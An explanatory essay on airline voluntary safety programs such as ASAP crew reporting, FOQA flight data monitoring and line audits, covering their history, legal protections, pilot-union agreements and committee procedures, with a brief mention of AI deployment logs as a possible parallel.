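# Airline voluntary safety programs and flight data monitoring, and what they offer as a model for AI deployment logs

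## What airlines record and why

In airline voluntary safety programs, airlines, their employees and a regulator study ordinary flights to find out what might cause a future accident. In flight data monitoring, software searches the recordings of flights that landed safely for moments when the aircraft went outside limits the airline has set. Crews also report their own mistakes, trained observers sit in on flights, and in the United States a national partnership pools what the airlines learn. Most of the American programs date from the 1990s and 2000s, but flight data monitoring is older and began in Europe.

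### Too few accidents to learn from

The world's airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Over the five years to 2025, there was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year at that average risk should expect a fatal accident about once in eleven years. If better training then halved the risk, the airline's managers would have almost no way of telling from the accident record. Assuming accidents strike independently, the chance of a decade without a fatal one is about 41% at the old risk and 64% at the new, so a clean decade would be plausible at either level.

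Even worldwide totals are noisy. IATA's measure of fatality risk nearly tripled, from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, and two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board in 2025.

Any single accident can also teach only so much. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets world standards for flying, compared accident investigation to a post-mortem in its manual *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002). A post-mortem establishes what killed one patient, but not how common the condition is among the living. Investigators also know how the flight ended, so a crew's decisions look worse to them than they could have looked in the cockpit. Investigation is still useful, according to the manual, because it uncovers technical failures that nobody had imagined and provides a frame of reference. Someone who had only watched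 normal flights would struggle to say which habits were dangerous.

Airlines look for precursors, which for their purposes are events or conditions that did no harm this time but belong to a chain that can end in an accident. Other definitions vary in breadth. A National Academy of Engineering workshop adopted a strict one, under which a precursor is something that has to happen, alone or with other events, before a particular kind of accident can follow. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* more loosely defines a precursor as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse situation. Some people also count shifts in a company's culture, which the workshop's organizers left out, as the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) explains.

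*Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a descent rate above 1,000 feet per minute on approach as a sample limit. A faster descent is a precursor even if the crew corrects it and lands normally, because an aircraft that reaches the runway with too much energy can land hard or run off the far end. If software finds 1,500 such descents in the imaginary airline's 500,000 flights, the event rate is 3 per thousand flights, which managers can act on and then track. Chance alone would move a yearly count of 1,500 by around 40, so if training halved the rate, the drop would be unmistakable within the year.

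To study those 1,500 descents, an analyst needs the aircraft type and the airport, but not the pilots' names. The airline de-identifies the data by removing anything that could tie a record to a particular flight, date or crew. It normally removes its own identity too before the data leave the company. If 900 of the descents were at one airport, the analyst has good reason to suspect the arrival procedure there.

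All of this depends on the premise that fewer precursors will mean fewer accidents. ICAO treated it as accepted that some number of incidents of one kind come before an accident of the same kind. That is plausible for steep descents, where the path from the event to the crash is short and well understood, but it does not follow that the same is true of every deviation a computer can count.

### Four sources of information

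Crews submit reports through the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). Employees report safety problems, including their own errors, and a joint committee resolves them through corrective action instead of punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) describes much of this information as otherwise unobtainable. A report can supply the reason for an event. In 2017 an airline crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower. A flight recorder would have shown that the aircraft landed in the wrong place, but not why. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), the crew explained that they had seen only taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights.

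Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the US program for flight data monitoring, is based on flight recordings. The airline retrieves data from the aircraft, often from an easily accessible recorder that can store over 2,000 separate measurements. Software then searches the data for exceedance events, which are moments when a value passes a preset limit. This allows the airline to find a problem even if nobody notices or admits it. However, ICAO pointed out that the readouts show how often and where exceedances occur, but not the human behavior that led to them.

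Airlines observe cockpit crews through the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer rides in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights, under a promise of confidentiality, and notes the difficulties the crew met, the errors they made and how they dealt with both. This catches errors that the crew corrected within seconds and shortcuts so habitual that no pilot would think to report them. It can also distinguish bad performance from a bad procedure. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the example that if 5% of crews get a spoken callout wrong, the problem may lie with those crews, but if half of them do, the evidence points to the callout procedure.

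Pooled industry data let an airline find out whether a problem is unique to it or industry-wide. In the US, airlines pool data through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Its history page lists seven airlines at the start in 2007 and over 220 operators now, including operators of business aircraft and helicopters. Pooling can also reveal faults in equipment that many airlines use. Pilots at various companies had been reporting terrain warnings they believed were false, and the combined data let analysts work out what was triggering them.

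In its guidance on cockpit observation, the FAA distinguishes the first three sources by point of view: recordings give the airplane's perspective, reports the pilot's, and observation a neutral third party's. Recordings can show what normal flying looks like, though only from the aircraft's side, because software can take routine operational measurements at the same point of every flight, whether or not any limit was passed. The FAA had described these measurements two years earlier in its FOQA guidance. It therefore overstates the limits of recordings when it says in the observation guidance that both recordings and reports depend on something having gone wrong, while observers sample everything.

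Airlines often use one source to follow up on what another finds. An audit might find that many crews continue unstable approaches, meaning approaches outside the airline's limits on factors such as speed and descent rate. The airline then rewrites its limits and uses flight data to check whether crews keep to them. This monitoring continues until the next audit, which the FAA recommends after three years.

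### The crashes of 1996 and what followed

British Airways and TAP Air Portugal pioneered flight data monitoring in the early 1960s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). Thirty years later, only about 25 airlines worldwide had similar programs. Some held back because of the cost, and others because they feared people might use the data for other purposes.

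A run of crashes changed matters in the United States. From July 1994 through January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to a history by the FAA analyst Robert Matthews for the Flight Safety Foundation (2007). They included ValuJet flight 592, which crashed in the Florida Everglades on May 11, 1996, killing 110 people, and TWA flight 800, which exploded off Long Island on July 17, killing 230.

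President Clinton set up a commission that August under Vice President Al Gore. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the US fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures and described it as "low, but flat" over two decades. The flat rate was a concern because the number of crashes would grow with traffic. Boeing projected that by 2015 an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week unless the global rate came down. The commission called for a fivefold (80%) cut in the US fatal accident rate within ten years. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, a second commission, mandated by Congress, also recommended an 80% reduction by 2007.

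The Gore commission wanted shared databases of deviations from normal operations. It thought the people working in the system were best placed to disclose these deviations, but warned that they would not do so if the information could get them fired or be used in an enforcement case.

Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to meet the target. It has one chair from each side, and its members include manufacturers, airlines, the FAA, NASA, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions. Membership is voluntary, but each organization sends officials senior enough to commit it to specific actions, and every member is expected to support what the team agrees on.

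CAST first targeted the kinds of accident that killed the most people: flying a sound aircraft into the ground, losing control in flight, and accidents on approach and landing. The crew's handling of the aircraft matters a great deal in these accidents, and the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security had attributed over 60% of accidents worldwide in the previous decade to flight crew error. Information about everyday flying was therefore far more valuable than the two 1996 crashes that led to CAST's creation would suggest. Investigators traced the ValuJet crash to a fire among oxygen generators in the cargo hold and the TWA crash to an exploding fuel tank, neither of which would have shown up in a record of how the pilots flew.

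CAST was still slow to look beyond accidents. Its first study team laid out the sequence of events in ten well-documented crashes into terrain and came up with 106 possible remedies. The team began to identify risk from incidents only in its later work on runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be. According to the ASIAS timeline, 2014 was the first year CAST adopted safety measures that no accident or incident had prompted.

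The new sources of data arrived over the same years. The FAA began introducing non-punitive reporting programs, including ASAP, in the late 1990s. A few US airlines also started FOQA programs in the 1990s, under an FAA policy that shielded them from enforcement based on the data. In 1996 Congress passed a law protecting voluntarily submitted safety information, and the regulations under it took effect from 2001. ICAO made flight data analysis an international standard for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms from January 2005. It is still voluntary for US airlines, as the FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024) confirms.

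Sources give different figures for the industry's progress toward its target. ASIAS gives an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate by 2007, while Matthews reported a 73% reduction in risk by the end of that fiscal year. The two figures seem to measure different things. CAST's analysts calculated the 73% by scoring each safety project against past accidents and estimating how much of the risk it would have removed, whereas ASIAS presents 83% as a change in the accident rate itself.

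The FAA writes and enforces the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so when it joins a voluntary program, it promises to limit its use of its own powers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and issues recommendations, but it cannot make anyone follow them. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centers for the US government, holds the airlines' data within ASIAS. The pilot unions, the largest of which is the Air Line Pilots Association, negotiate the terms on which an airline may use data about their members. They also usually choose the gatekeeper, the only person who can link flight data to a named crew.

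### From finding a hazard to checking the remedy

Airlines now do this work within a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for managing risk that US law requires. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the current federal text, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident, and risk as the combined predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's effects. The four steps are to find the hazards, assess the risk of each, act to reduce it, and check that the action worked. The FAA gives the example of an airline that flies in very cold places. The airline reviews every part of its de-icing operation at each airport, judges the risk from bad de-icing to be high, introduces recurrent training and inspections of the firms that supply the fluid, and then tracks how often mistakes still occur. Crew reports, flight recordings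 and cockpit observation serve mainly the first and last steps. Finding a hazard achieves little if the middle two steps fail, as the collision near Washington in January 2025 showed.

AI developers hold large deployment logs, which record a system's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use. It is not yet settled whether developers can search these logs for precursors the way airlines search flight data.

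## Agreeing how pilots' data may be used

An airline has to agree with its pilots on how it will use their data before any of these programs can work. Crews can withhold reports, and although they cannot stop the flight recorder, their union can block access to its data. John O'Brien of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2004 that a company normally cannot release flight data without the pilot group's consent, and that the pilots cannot release it without the company's.

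The terms of an agreement also determine how much the airline can learn. Air France signed one with its pilot unions in 1974, but for the next 13 years its policy was not to ask crews why an event had happened. The policy changed in 1987, when a trusted third party became responsible for keeping crews' identities confidential.

### What each side fears and gains

Pilots worry that their employer will discipline them, that the FAA will act against their licenses, that lawyers will use the data after an accident, and that their mistakes will end up in the news. Recordings raise a further concern. In AVweb's *FOQA*, written before the FAA settled its rules, an aviation lawyer pointed out that a pilot decides what to put in a report, whereas somebody else interprets a recording. In return for accepting these risks, pilots get a way to have bad procedures changed, and sometimes proof that they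 were not at fault. At the Brazilian airline TAM, flight data showed that a crew whose aircraft had run off a runway had followed every procedure correctly.

Airlines fear FAA penalties too, and removing pilots' names from the data does nothing to protect the company. They also fear lawsuits. If a hard landing damages an aircraft, a plaintiff could show that the airline already had data on many earlier ones. And no airline wants competitors to see its weak points, so proposals for sharing data usually let each airline compare itself with an industry average that can't be traced to a particular company. The main benefit to airlines is fewer accidents, but some benefits can come sooner. TAM, for example, reported saving about 25% on its insurance premiums.

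The regulator worries that it will lose the power to punish. FAA lawyers questioned whether the agency could lawfully ignore evidence of violations. But the FAA was giving up less than it seemed, because it would not have seen most of this evidence without some promise of protection. Until 2003, US airlines with approved programs did not let even summary statistics leave their premises, according to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022).

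### The contract and the gatekeeper

The first protection is a letter of agreement between the airline and the union. In it, the airline typically promises not to punish pilots based on flight data unless the data show willful misconduct or a serious violation of standard procedures. The two sides can still disagree about what counts as serious. The letter binds only those who signed it, not the FAA, prosecutors or courts.

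Pilots without a union depend on whatever policy the company adopts. When the Flight Safety Foundation was planning flight data monitoring for business jets, its advisers expected personnel departments to refuse a formal agreement with employees who had no union. They proposed sending the recordings to an outside firm, which would normally give managers only combined, de-identified results.

The second protection is the gatekeeper, who is typically a working captain. Under the FAA's guidance, which the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted, the software hides the crew's identity as one of its first steps. The gatekeeper has a secure way to recover it for a limited time. Nobody can follow up with a pilot unless the gatekeeper agrees, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot personally.

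In the guidance's example, an airline might count every flight that banks beyond 45 degrees and watch the trend without talking to anyone. If a flight reaches 60 degrees, the monitoring team may want to know what was happening in the cockpit, and it asks the gatekeeper to find out.

This arrangement depends heavily on one person. Management could pressure the gatekeeper or try to identify the crew some other way. Pilots who trust the current gatekeeper may still worry about the next one.

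### Removing identities and deleting records

De-identifying data soon enough protects pilots even if the contract fails. In 1992 a Flight Safety Foundation working group concluded that airlines should destroy all data identifying an airline, flight or crew member as soon as possible. O'Brien thought the usual protections might not hold after a major accident, so an airline should keep only de-identified totals and trends.

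That still leaves the most recent flights and the trends themselves exposed. O'Brien thought an airline had little to fear from a court seeing its trends if it could show it had acted on them. An airline that had noticed a problem and done nothing would be in a much worse position.

Once the link between the data and the crew is deleted, however, the airline can no longer ask the crew for an explanation, and it may not notice that one pilot was behind several events.

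### What the FAA promises

The FAA made its own promise in a regulation, 14 CFR 13.401, which took effect on November 30, 2001. The agency will not use data from an approved program in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, "except for criminal or deliberate acts." Airlines and pilots' associations had said they would stop taking part without this promise, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). In its first draft, the agency had kept the option of using the data for what it called remedial enforcement, but it dropped this from the final rule.

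To get the protection, an airline submits a plan that specifies which data it will collect and how it will act on them. It must also send the FAA summary statistics and report each corrective action. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to fix a problem that the data reveal, or if it lets a pattern of violations continue after a warning. Even then, the airline loses protection only for data it obtains afterwards.

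The rule has several gaps:

- It does not cover a program that the FAA has not approved, or data that the approved plan leaves out.
- It says nothing about discipline by the airline, which is a matter for the contract.
- It restrains the FAA, but not prosecutors or courts.

The AVweb article also warned that pilots would not be able to use flight data to defend themselves if the FAA could not use it to prosecute them.

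Participation has grown under the rule. The FAA had approved 14 programs by June 2004, and a January 2026 notice listed 57 airlines with existing plans and 12 new applicants, according to PRIA's *Pilots' Data Dashboards Get FAA Green Light* (2026). Writing for the pilots' union ALPA, Jangelis (2026) argued that the plans help build pilots' trust and that the FAA should keep reviewing existing programs as well as new ones.

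A separate set of rules, 14 CFR part 193, covers public disclosure. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but a 1996 law lets the FAA refuse requests for voluntarily submitted safety information. Since April 2003, an FAA order has extended this protection to FOQA. The protection covers an airline's statistics, its reports and corrective actions, and its identity. The FAA can still publish de-identified summaries to justify a new rule or warn people about a problem they need to fix. It can also release information to support enforcement against criminal or deliberate acts.

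Other government agencies must agree in writing to the same limits before they receive the data. An FAA order (2023) sets the same condition for ASAP reports. These conditions cannot prevent a leak, and the FAA acknowledged that airlines feared one. It said it would have to show them, step by step, that its safeguards worked.

### Courts remain the largest gap

The FAA cannot limit a court's authority by regulation, so airlines have had to fight disclosure one lawsuit at a time, as GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) noted, with inconsistent results. After a 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, a federal court ruled that the privilege the airline claimed did not protect its voluntarily collected safety data. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, another federal court rejected the same privilege but recognized a new, limited one, and did not make the airline hand over its data. Lowe, Pfleiderer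 and Chidester (2012) describe both cases in *Perceptions and Efficacy of Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Programs Among Small-Scale Operators*.

Comair lost a later case over the confidentiality of its ASAP reports. In August 2006 one of its jets tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. A federal judge upheld an order to release the reports because Congress could have passed a law to keep them confidential but never had. Congress had restricted the use of cockpit voice recorder transcripts in court, and the Flight Safety Foundation's lawyer called for similar protection for ASAP reports, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

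### How four airlines lost their pilot reporting programs

The programs' worst setback in these years came from disputes inside the airlines. Delta's pilot ASAP ended in November 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. American's program, which dated from 1994, was the oldest in the country, and other airlines had used it as a model.

In each case, the airline and the union disagreed about when the company could penalize pilots for mistakes they had admitted in reports. American's pilot union, the Allied Pilots Association, accused the airline of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, NBC DFW reported. In a December 2008 news story, *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program*, the union's safety chief blamed a lack of trust, while American's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew the program. Contract talks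 were also under way at the time, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008). The acting head of the FAA urged everyone to keep safety separate from labor issues.

The airline, the union or the FAA could also end a program by declining to renew it, because each program expired after two years unless all three agreed to continue. American's safety manager thought the problems probably would not have come up without this requirement, and noted that FOQA had no such deadline. ALPA's safety chairman wanted to keep some form of renewal because trust depends on the people involved, and new people have to build it again. The deadline probably explains why these disputes closed the programs so abruptly, but not why pilots felt the airlines had treated them unfairly. A permanent program that pilots distrusted might have stayed open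 but received few reports.

Delta and ALPA agreed on January 28, 2009 to bring back a revised program. It resembled the existing one at Northwest Airlines, which had merged with Delta three months earlier. ISHN's *Delta rejoins Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) reports that the FAA then urged American and US Airways to settle their disputes too. Talks at the other three airlines were continuing that February, with varying success.

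Mechanics as well as pilots have pulled out. On August 2, 2010, the union representing Comair's mechanics left the ASAP it had joined in 2008. The union, which represented 530 mechanics, said the airline had disciplined members for filing reports, according to FlightGlobal. AINonline's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) quotes the union's district president as saying it no longer had "any faith" that anyone would run the program by the rules.

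These failures were exceptions. At the end of 2008 the FAA counted nearly 170 ASAPs at more than 70 operators.

### Pilots' attitudes to flight data monitoring

FAA researchers ran two surveys in early 2010 using the same questionnaire. Pfleiderer and Chidester (2011) collected answers from 199 pilots at an unnamed airline for *Establishing the Reliability and Validity of the Perceptions of Flight Operations Quality Assurance Questionnaire*. Lowe and colleagues surveyed 83 of the roughly 180 pilots at an FAA flight operation that had been monitoring flight data since 2006.

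| View of FOQA | Airline pilots | Government pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Did not trust management not to misuse the data | 74% | 36% |
| Worried about disciplinary action | 77% | 46% |
| Worried about FAA enforcement | 71% | 45% |
| Worried about release under the Freedom of Information Act | 79% | 54% |
| Thought it had hurt or would hurt morale | 19% | 28% |

The airline percentages exclude pilots who had no opinion. Despite the distrust among airline pilots, 93% expected the program to improve safety.

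Federal rules had covered both enforcement and public release for years, so the pilots who gave those answers either did not know about the rules or did not believe them. Lowe and colleagues suggested that operators regularly remind pilots of the protections and tell them each time the protections are honored. A quarter of the airline pilots also disagreed that only gatekeepers could find out who had flown a particular flight.

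The government pilots may have had greater trust because they were strongly protected against discipline, or because they had a different employer and different managers. Two organizations are too few to separate these explanations. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and because the answers were anonymous, a pilot could have responded twice.

### Data from outside the program

All these protections depend on the data coming from the airline's own program, but outsiders can now collect flight data themselves. Since January 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most US airspace to carry ADS-B, a system that continually broadcasts their position. Anyone can receive the signal, which gives an aircraft's track and ground speed, and use it to derive the aircraft's airspeed and bank angle. Websites also offer recordings of air traffic control radio. An outsider can therefore spot an unstable approach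 without the airline's data.

James Norman, an airline pilot and gatekeeper, warned in *De-risking FOQA* (2021) that such data can be used for enforcement because 13.401 covers only data obtained through a FOQA program. He wants contracts to state that "all data is FOQA data", including data from engine monitoring, text messages between aircraft and the ground, and the entertainment system. Without such a clause, an airline that had promised not to punish a pilot over an event in its flight recordings might be free to do so using public data on the same event.

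This argument is convincing against the employer. It is weaker against outsiders, because a contract cannot turn a public broadcast into FOQA data for the FAA's purposes. In 2003, the FAA rejected a commenter's similar request to protect any other data that an airline submitted with its FOQA data. The agency replied that it could not protect something undefined, and that doing so would let an airline shield unrelated information just by including it.

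A clause this broad might also interfere with ordinary work, such as using engine data for maintenance, by giving a union a say in matters unrelated to how pilots fly. A narrower clause might be enough if it barred the airline from punishing pilots on the basis of any recording of their flying, with the usual exceptions, and did not restrict other uses. Norman himself treats non-punitive language as the minimum.

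Some airlines now let pilots look up their own flights on cockpit tablets or personal dashboards and compare them with a wider group. Pilots can find out whether a landing was hard or an approach was stable, and they may well learn more from this than from a fleet-wide bulletin. But to show pilots their own history, the system has to keep the link between name and flight, which gatekeepers guard and retention limits are meant to erase. An airline that introduces dashboards therefore needs to settle who else can open them and how long the records last.

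Cockpit cameras could reopen the whole negotiation over pilots' data. The NTSB has recommended them, partly because they could show how crews handled the controls before a crash, but pilot unions strongly oppose them.

### Whether protection shelters poor performance

These agreements do not protect pilots from consequences in the most serious cases. The FAA's promise excludes criminal and deliberate acts, the typical contract excludes willful misconduct and serious violations, and ASAP has its own exclusions, including drug and alcohol cases and intentional falsification.

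Honest mistakes can still lead to retraining. At TAM, captains had to review the most serious class of flight data events with designated pilots who kept the matter confidential. The airline reported that these events fell by 82% under the program, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the drop the reviews caused.

Lowe and colleagues tested a milder approach, in which pilots at the government operation received quarterly bulletins that reported what the data showed without singling anyone out. The researchers analyzed two kinds of event, descending too fast and flying too fast at low altitude, over 5,194 flights. Bulletins mentioned one or the other on 20 occasions. Seven of these preceded a statistically significant, lasting fall in the event rate, and none preceded a significant rise. The bulletins reported recent increases, so some of the falls might have happened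 anyway. Still, the results suggest that pilots can improve without being threatened.

The objection is stronger when a pilot repeatedly makes honest mistakes. If the gatekeeper can see names only for a short time, a pattern spread over a year could go unnoticed. The airline would then have to identify that pilot through simulator tests and check flights.

How much safety information an airline would lose by punishing people depends on where the information comes from. The Flight Safety Foundation and others have estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary disclosure would be lost if participants faced prosecution and penalties. That estimate deserves some caution because it is so precise and comes from campaigners for protection. But the reasoning is sound for crew reports, since often only the pilot knows what happened.

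The case for protecting pilots is weaker for recordings, which exist whatever the pilot wants. Still, Edmond Soliday, a former head of safety at United Airlines, worried that without protection a pilot would start to "manage the disc" instead of the flight. France made flight data monitoring compulsory in 2000, but Air France's head of safety said that nothing really changed for its pilots, who had already had an agreement with the airline for 26 years.

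## Running a crew reporting program

In an ASAP, a joint committee reviews each report, decides whether the program's protections apply, and works out what should change. The FAA describes the procedure in Advisory Circular 120-66C of March 2020. The circular is not legally binding, but the FAA does not accept program agreements that depart from it.

### An invented report, from filing to closure

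The following case is invented, but each step follows the circular.

An airline, its pilots' union and the FAA sign a memorandum of understanding based on the FAA's template, in which the FAA promises to take no enforcement action over reports the committee accepts. Any of the three can leave at any time, but the memorandum's terms still apply to reports already in progress. Programs used to have a two-year expiry date, which helped to close four airlines' programs. They now continue indefinitely, and the parties review them every two years.

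One evening a controller clears one of the airline's jets to descend to 11,000 feet. The captain hears and reads back 10,000, and the controller misses the mistake. The first officer also misses it because he is on the second radio asking the company for a gate. The controller notices when the jet passes 10,500 feet and tells the crew to climb. No other aircraft is nearby. The captain files a report that night.

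The report goes first to the ASAP manager, who runs the program day to day. The manager logs it, checks whether the same pilot was involved in earlier violations, and sends it to the committee before the next meeting, with the names removed if the airline has chosen that option. The manager may also be the company's voting member, although the FAA considers this less than ideal. American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees* recommends a manager without a vote, who has more time for research and can step in when the members argue.

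The event review committee has one member each from the company's management, the union and the FAA. The FAA member, an inspector, must attend this meeting because leaving an assigned altitude is an apparent violation. The inspector brings the radio recording and the radar data, and the committee telephones the captain. American Institutes for Research suggests deciding before such a call what the committee wants to learn and who will introduce everyone. It also suggests asking others who do the job whether the event was a one-off. In this case, other pilots say they all call for a gate at the same point on this arrival, because that is the procedure in the company manual. The committee now has two causes to address, a misheard number and a procedure that takes one pilot off the controller's frequency during the descent.

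The members have to reach consensus, meaning a result each of them can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. The union's member would prefer no action and the inspector a simulator session, so they settle on a short course on confirming altitudes. The members' bosses are not supposed to overrule them.

If the three had failed to agree on a report like this one, the FAA inspector alone would have decided whether to accept it. The same applies to reports that raise a question about someone's qualifications or medical fitness. This power presumably gives the inspector more influence in the discussion, even when nobody mentions it.

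The first officer has not filed a report, so the committee invites him to file one by a set deadline. He does, and the committee treats his report like the captain's. If he had ignored the invitation, the inspector would have referred his part in the event to an FAA office for investigation.

Both pilots take the course, which should not appear in their official training records or personnel files. If the captain had refused, the committee would have excluded her report and she would have lost her protection. Once all the committee members are satisfied, they close both reports, and each pilot learns the outcome.

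The committee also recommends that crews call for a gate earlier in the descent. The manager passes this to the head of flight operations, who declines because gate assignments change too often for an early call to be useful. The manager records the refusal and the reason.

Once a year, the committee reviews its database to check whether its fixes have worked and whether later changes to a manual, checklist or training course have undone them. The airline must keep the data for at least two years so that the committee can do this. In the invented case, the members find seven more altitude deviations on the same arrival, four of them while a pilot was on the second radio, and send the recommendation back with this stronger evidence.

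### Which reports the committee accepts

Since the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, the law has presumed that a report qualifies. The committee can still reject it after a review. Anyone who circulates the report within the airline before the review ends must attach a disclaimer that it may be ineligible.

The committee excludes a report if it involves any of the following:

- **One of the "Big Five".** These are criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.
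- **Reckless conduct.** The FAA defines this as gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety or a safety standard.
- **Intentional conduct.** The employee knew that the act broke the rules. There is a narrow exception for a captain who departs from a rule to deal with an emergency in flight.
- **An event outside the employee's job.**

It may also exclude a repeat violation by the same person if it has already addressed the cause with corrective action.

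The reporting deadline used to be stricter. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), an employee typically had to report within 24 hours after the end of the working day or after first learning of the possible violation. The committee can now accept a late report if it thinks doing so is in the best interest of safety.

The consequences of exclusion depend on the reason for it.

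| Committee's decision | What the FAA may do | What the airline may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Take no action against the employee | Discipline the employee only on evidence it obtained independently |
| Exclude under the Big Five | Use the whole report and the committee's interviews as evidence, and inform law enforcement | Use the report to support discipline |
| Exclude for another reason | Open its own investigation, prompted by the basic facts of the event, without using the report as evidence | Discipline the employee only on evidence it obtained independently |

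An excluded report also loses its protection from public disclosure.

Pilots have disputed these definitions. A 2014 draft of the circular tied reckless conduct to a risk matrix, a grid that combines an outcome's likelihood and severity. In *FAA Proposed Changes to ASAP Program*, a thread on an airline pilots' forum, one participant objected that a high risk does not make the conduct behind it reckless. Others predicted that pilots would report less, though the pilot who started the thread conceded that the FAA had a point about repeatedly excusing the same deviations. These few posts are weak evidence of what pilots in general thought, but the objection to the matrix was sound because an honest mistake can be extremely dangerous. The final definition does not mention the matrix.

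The rule on intentional conduct limits what an airline can learn. Pilots who knowingly skip a step to save time have good reason not to report it, even if everyone at the airline skips the same step. In one of the FAA's worked examples from 2002, a newly hired mechanic used an unapproved lubricant on an engine valve because his supervisor told him to. The committee excludes his report because his action was intentional. The FAA could then investigate both of them, but mechanics at other airlines whose supervisors give similar instructions will be less inclined to report them. Airlines have to find such habits in other ways, such as cockpit observation.

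### Events that only the reporter knows about

The FAA calls a report "sole-source" if all the evidence of the event comes from ASAP reports. The invented case is not sole-source, because the controller noticed the descent. If nobody had noticed, the captain's report would probably have been the airline's only way of finding out. The flight recorder would have shown a normal descent to 10,000 feet, but not that the controller had said 11,000.

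The committee cannot reject a sole-source report for being late. This makes sense because a report that arrives three weeks after an event is better than none.

When the FAA has its own evidence, such as information from a controller or a hotline complaint, it investigates even if the committee rejects the report. If the committee accepts the report, the inspector on the committee takes over the investigation, even if another FAA office has already begun one, and the employee faces no FAA action. Under the stricter system in place until October 2015, the FAA closed an accepted report with a warning notice or a letter of correction if there was enough independent evidence of a violation.

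The airline, however, may still discipline an employee using information it obtained independently. American Airlines and its pilots' union could not agree on how to limit this power before their program lapsed in 2008. A pilot whose company already knows about the mistake therefore gets firm protection from the regulator but much weaker protection from the employer.

### Retraining a pilot is easier than changing a procedure

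The committee has power over individual pilots, because a pilot who does not complete the corrective action loses the protection, but the company may carry out, modify or decline a systemic recommendation. The manager must record the reason for a refusal and should raise systemic problems with senior managers at the company and the FAA.

Under the stricter 2002 guidance, an airline would ordinarily lose its program if it failed to carry out corrective action that the whole committee found acceptable. That threat was probably too drastic to be credible, since ending the program would have punished the employees and cut off the FAA's own information. But without it, the committee has to rely on persuasion.

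Little evidence shows how often companies refuse a committee's recommendations. In the FAA's annual reviews, four of ten pilot committees said the company had not implemented some of their recommendations in fiscal year 2005, compared with four of twelve in 2006 and none of four in 2007. These samples are far too small to show a trend. A refusal can also be correct, because a committee sees the reports but not always the cost of a change or the new risks it might create.

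The imbalance could still distort a committee's work. Its three members need to close each report, and an hour of training for the pilot is easy to agree on and carry out. In the invented case, training would help with mishearing, but every other crew flying that arrival would still have one pilot off the frequency.

### What researchers saw in the meetings

*Fast Pragmatic Safety Decisions* (Ganter, Dean and Cloer, 2000) describes the pilot committee at American Airlines, based on observations made in 1999 for Sandia National Laboratories with FAA funding. The committee met every week in Fort Worth. Its three representatives sat at a table with binders of reports, surrounded by a coordinator, technical advisers and "fact finders", who would leave the room to look up a missing detail and return minutes or hours later. The representatives often argued, for example when the union's representative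 thought a pilot was being blamed unfairly, or when the FAA's representative thought a rule was clear and the other two found it ambiguous. They often used the text of the regulations to settle a disagreement. When they resolved a case, they all tore the page out of their binders and added it to a pile for shredding.

The researchers concluded that the program appeared to be highly effective at identifying subtle hazards, but their study cannot really support this. They observed one committee, had no comparison group, and set out to examine how the members worked together rather than the confidential events. The study is better evidence that people with opposing interests can reach agreement case after case.

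American Institutes for Research later spent 12 months on a broader study for the FAA. The researchers interviewed experts, visited committees for pilots, dispatchers, mechanics and flight attendants, and identified 36 best practices. The FAA chose the committees because it considered them high performers. Because the researchers did not visit weak committees, the study cannot show which practices, if any, make a committee perform well.

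Some of the advice is convincing anyway. The researchers distinguish between reports and events, because two pilots and a flight attendant may all write about the same incident. An analyst who counts these as three incidents will overstate the problem, and will mistake a greater willingness to report for a rise in incidents. The researchers also want the person filing the report to classify the event and its causes, since that person was there, and the committee to check the classification.

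### The Inspector General's criticisms

The most critical review is the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). The auditors examined the programs at Continental, Comair and Delta. They interviewed those involved and read the FAA's summaries, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the reports themselves.

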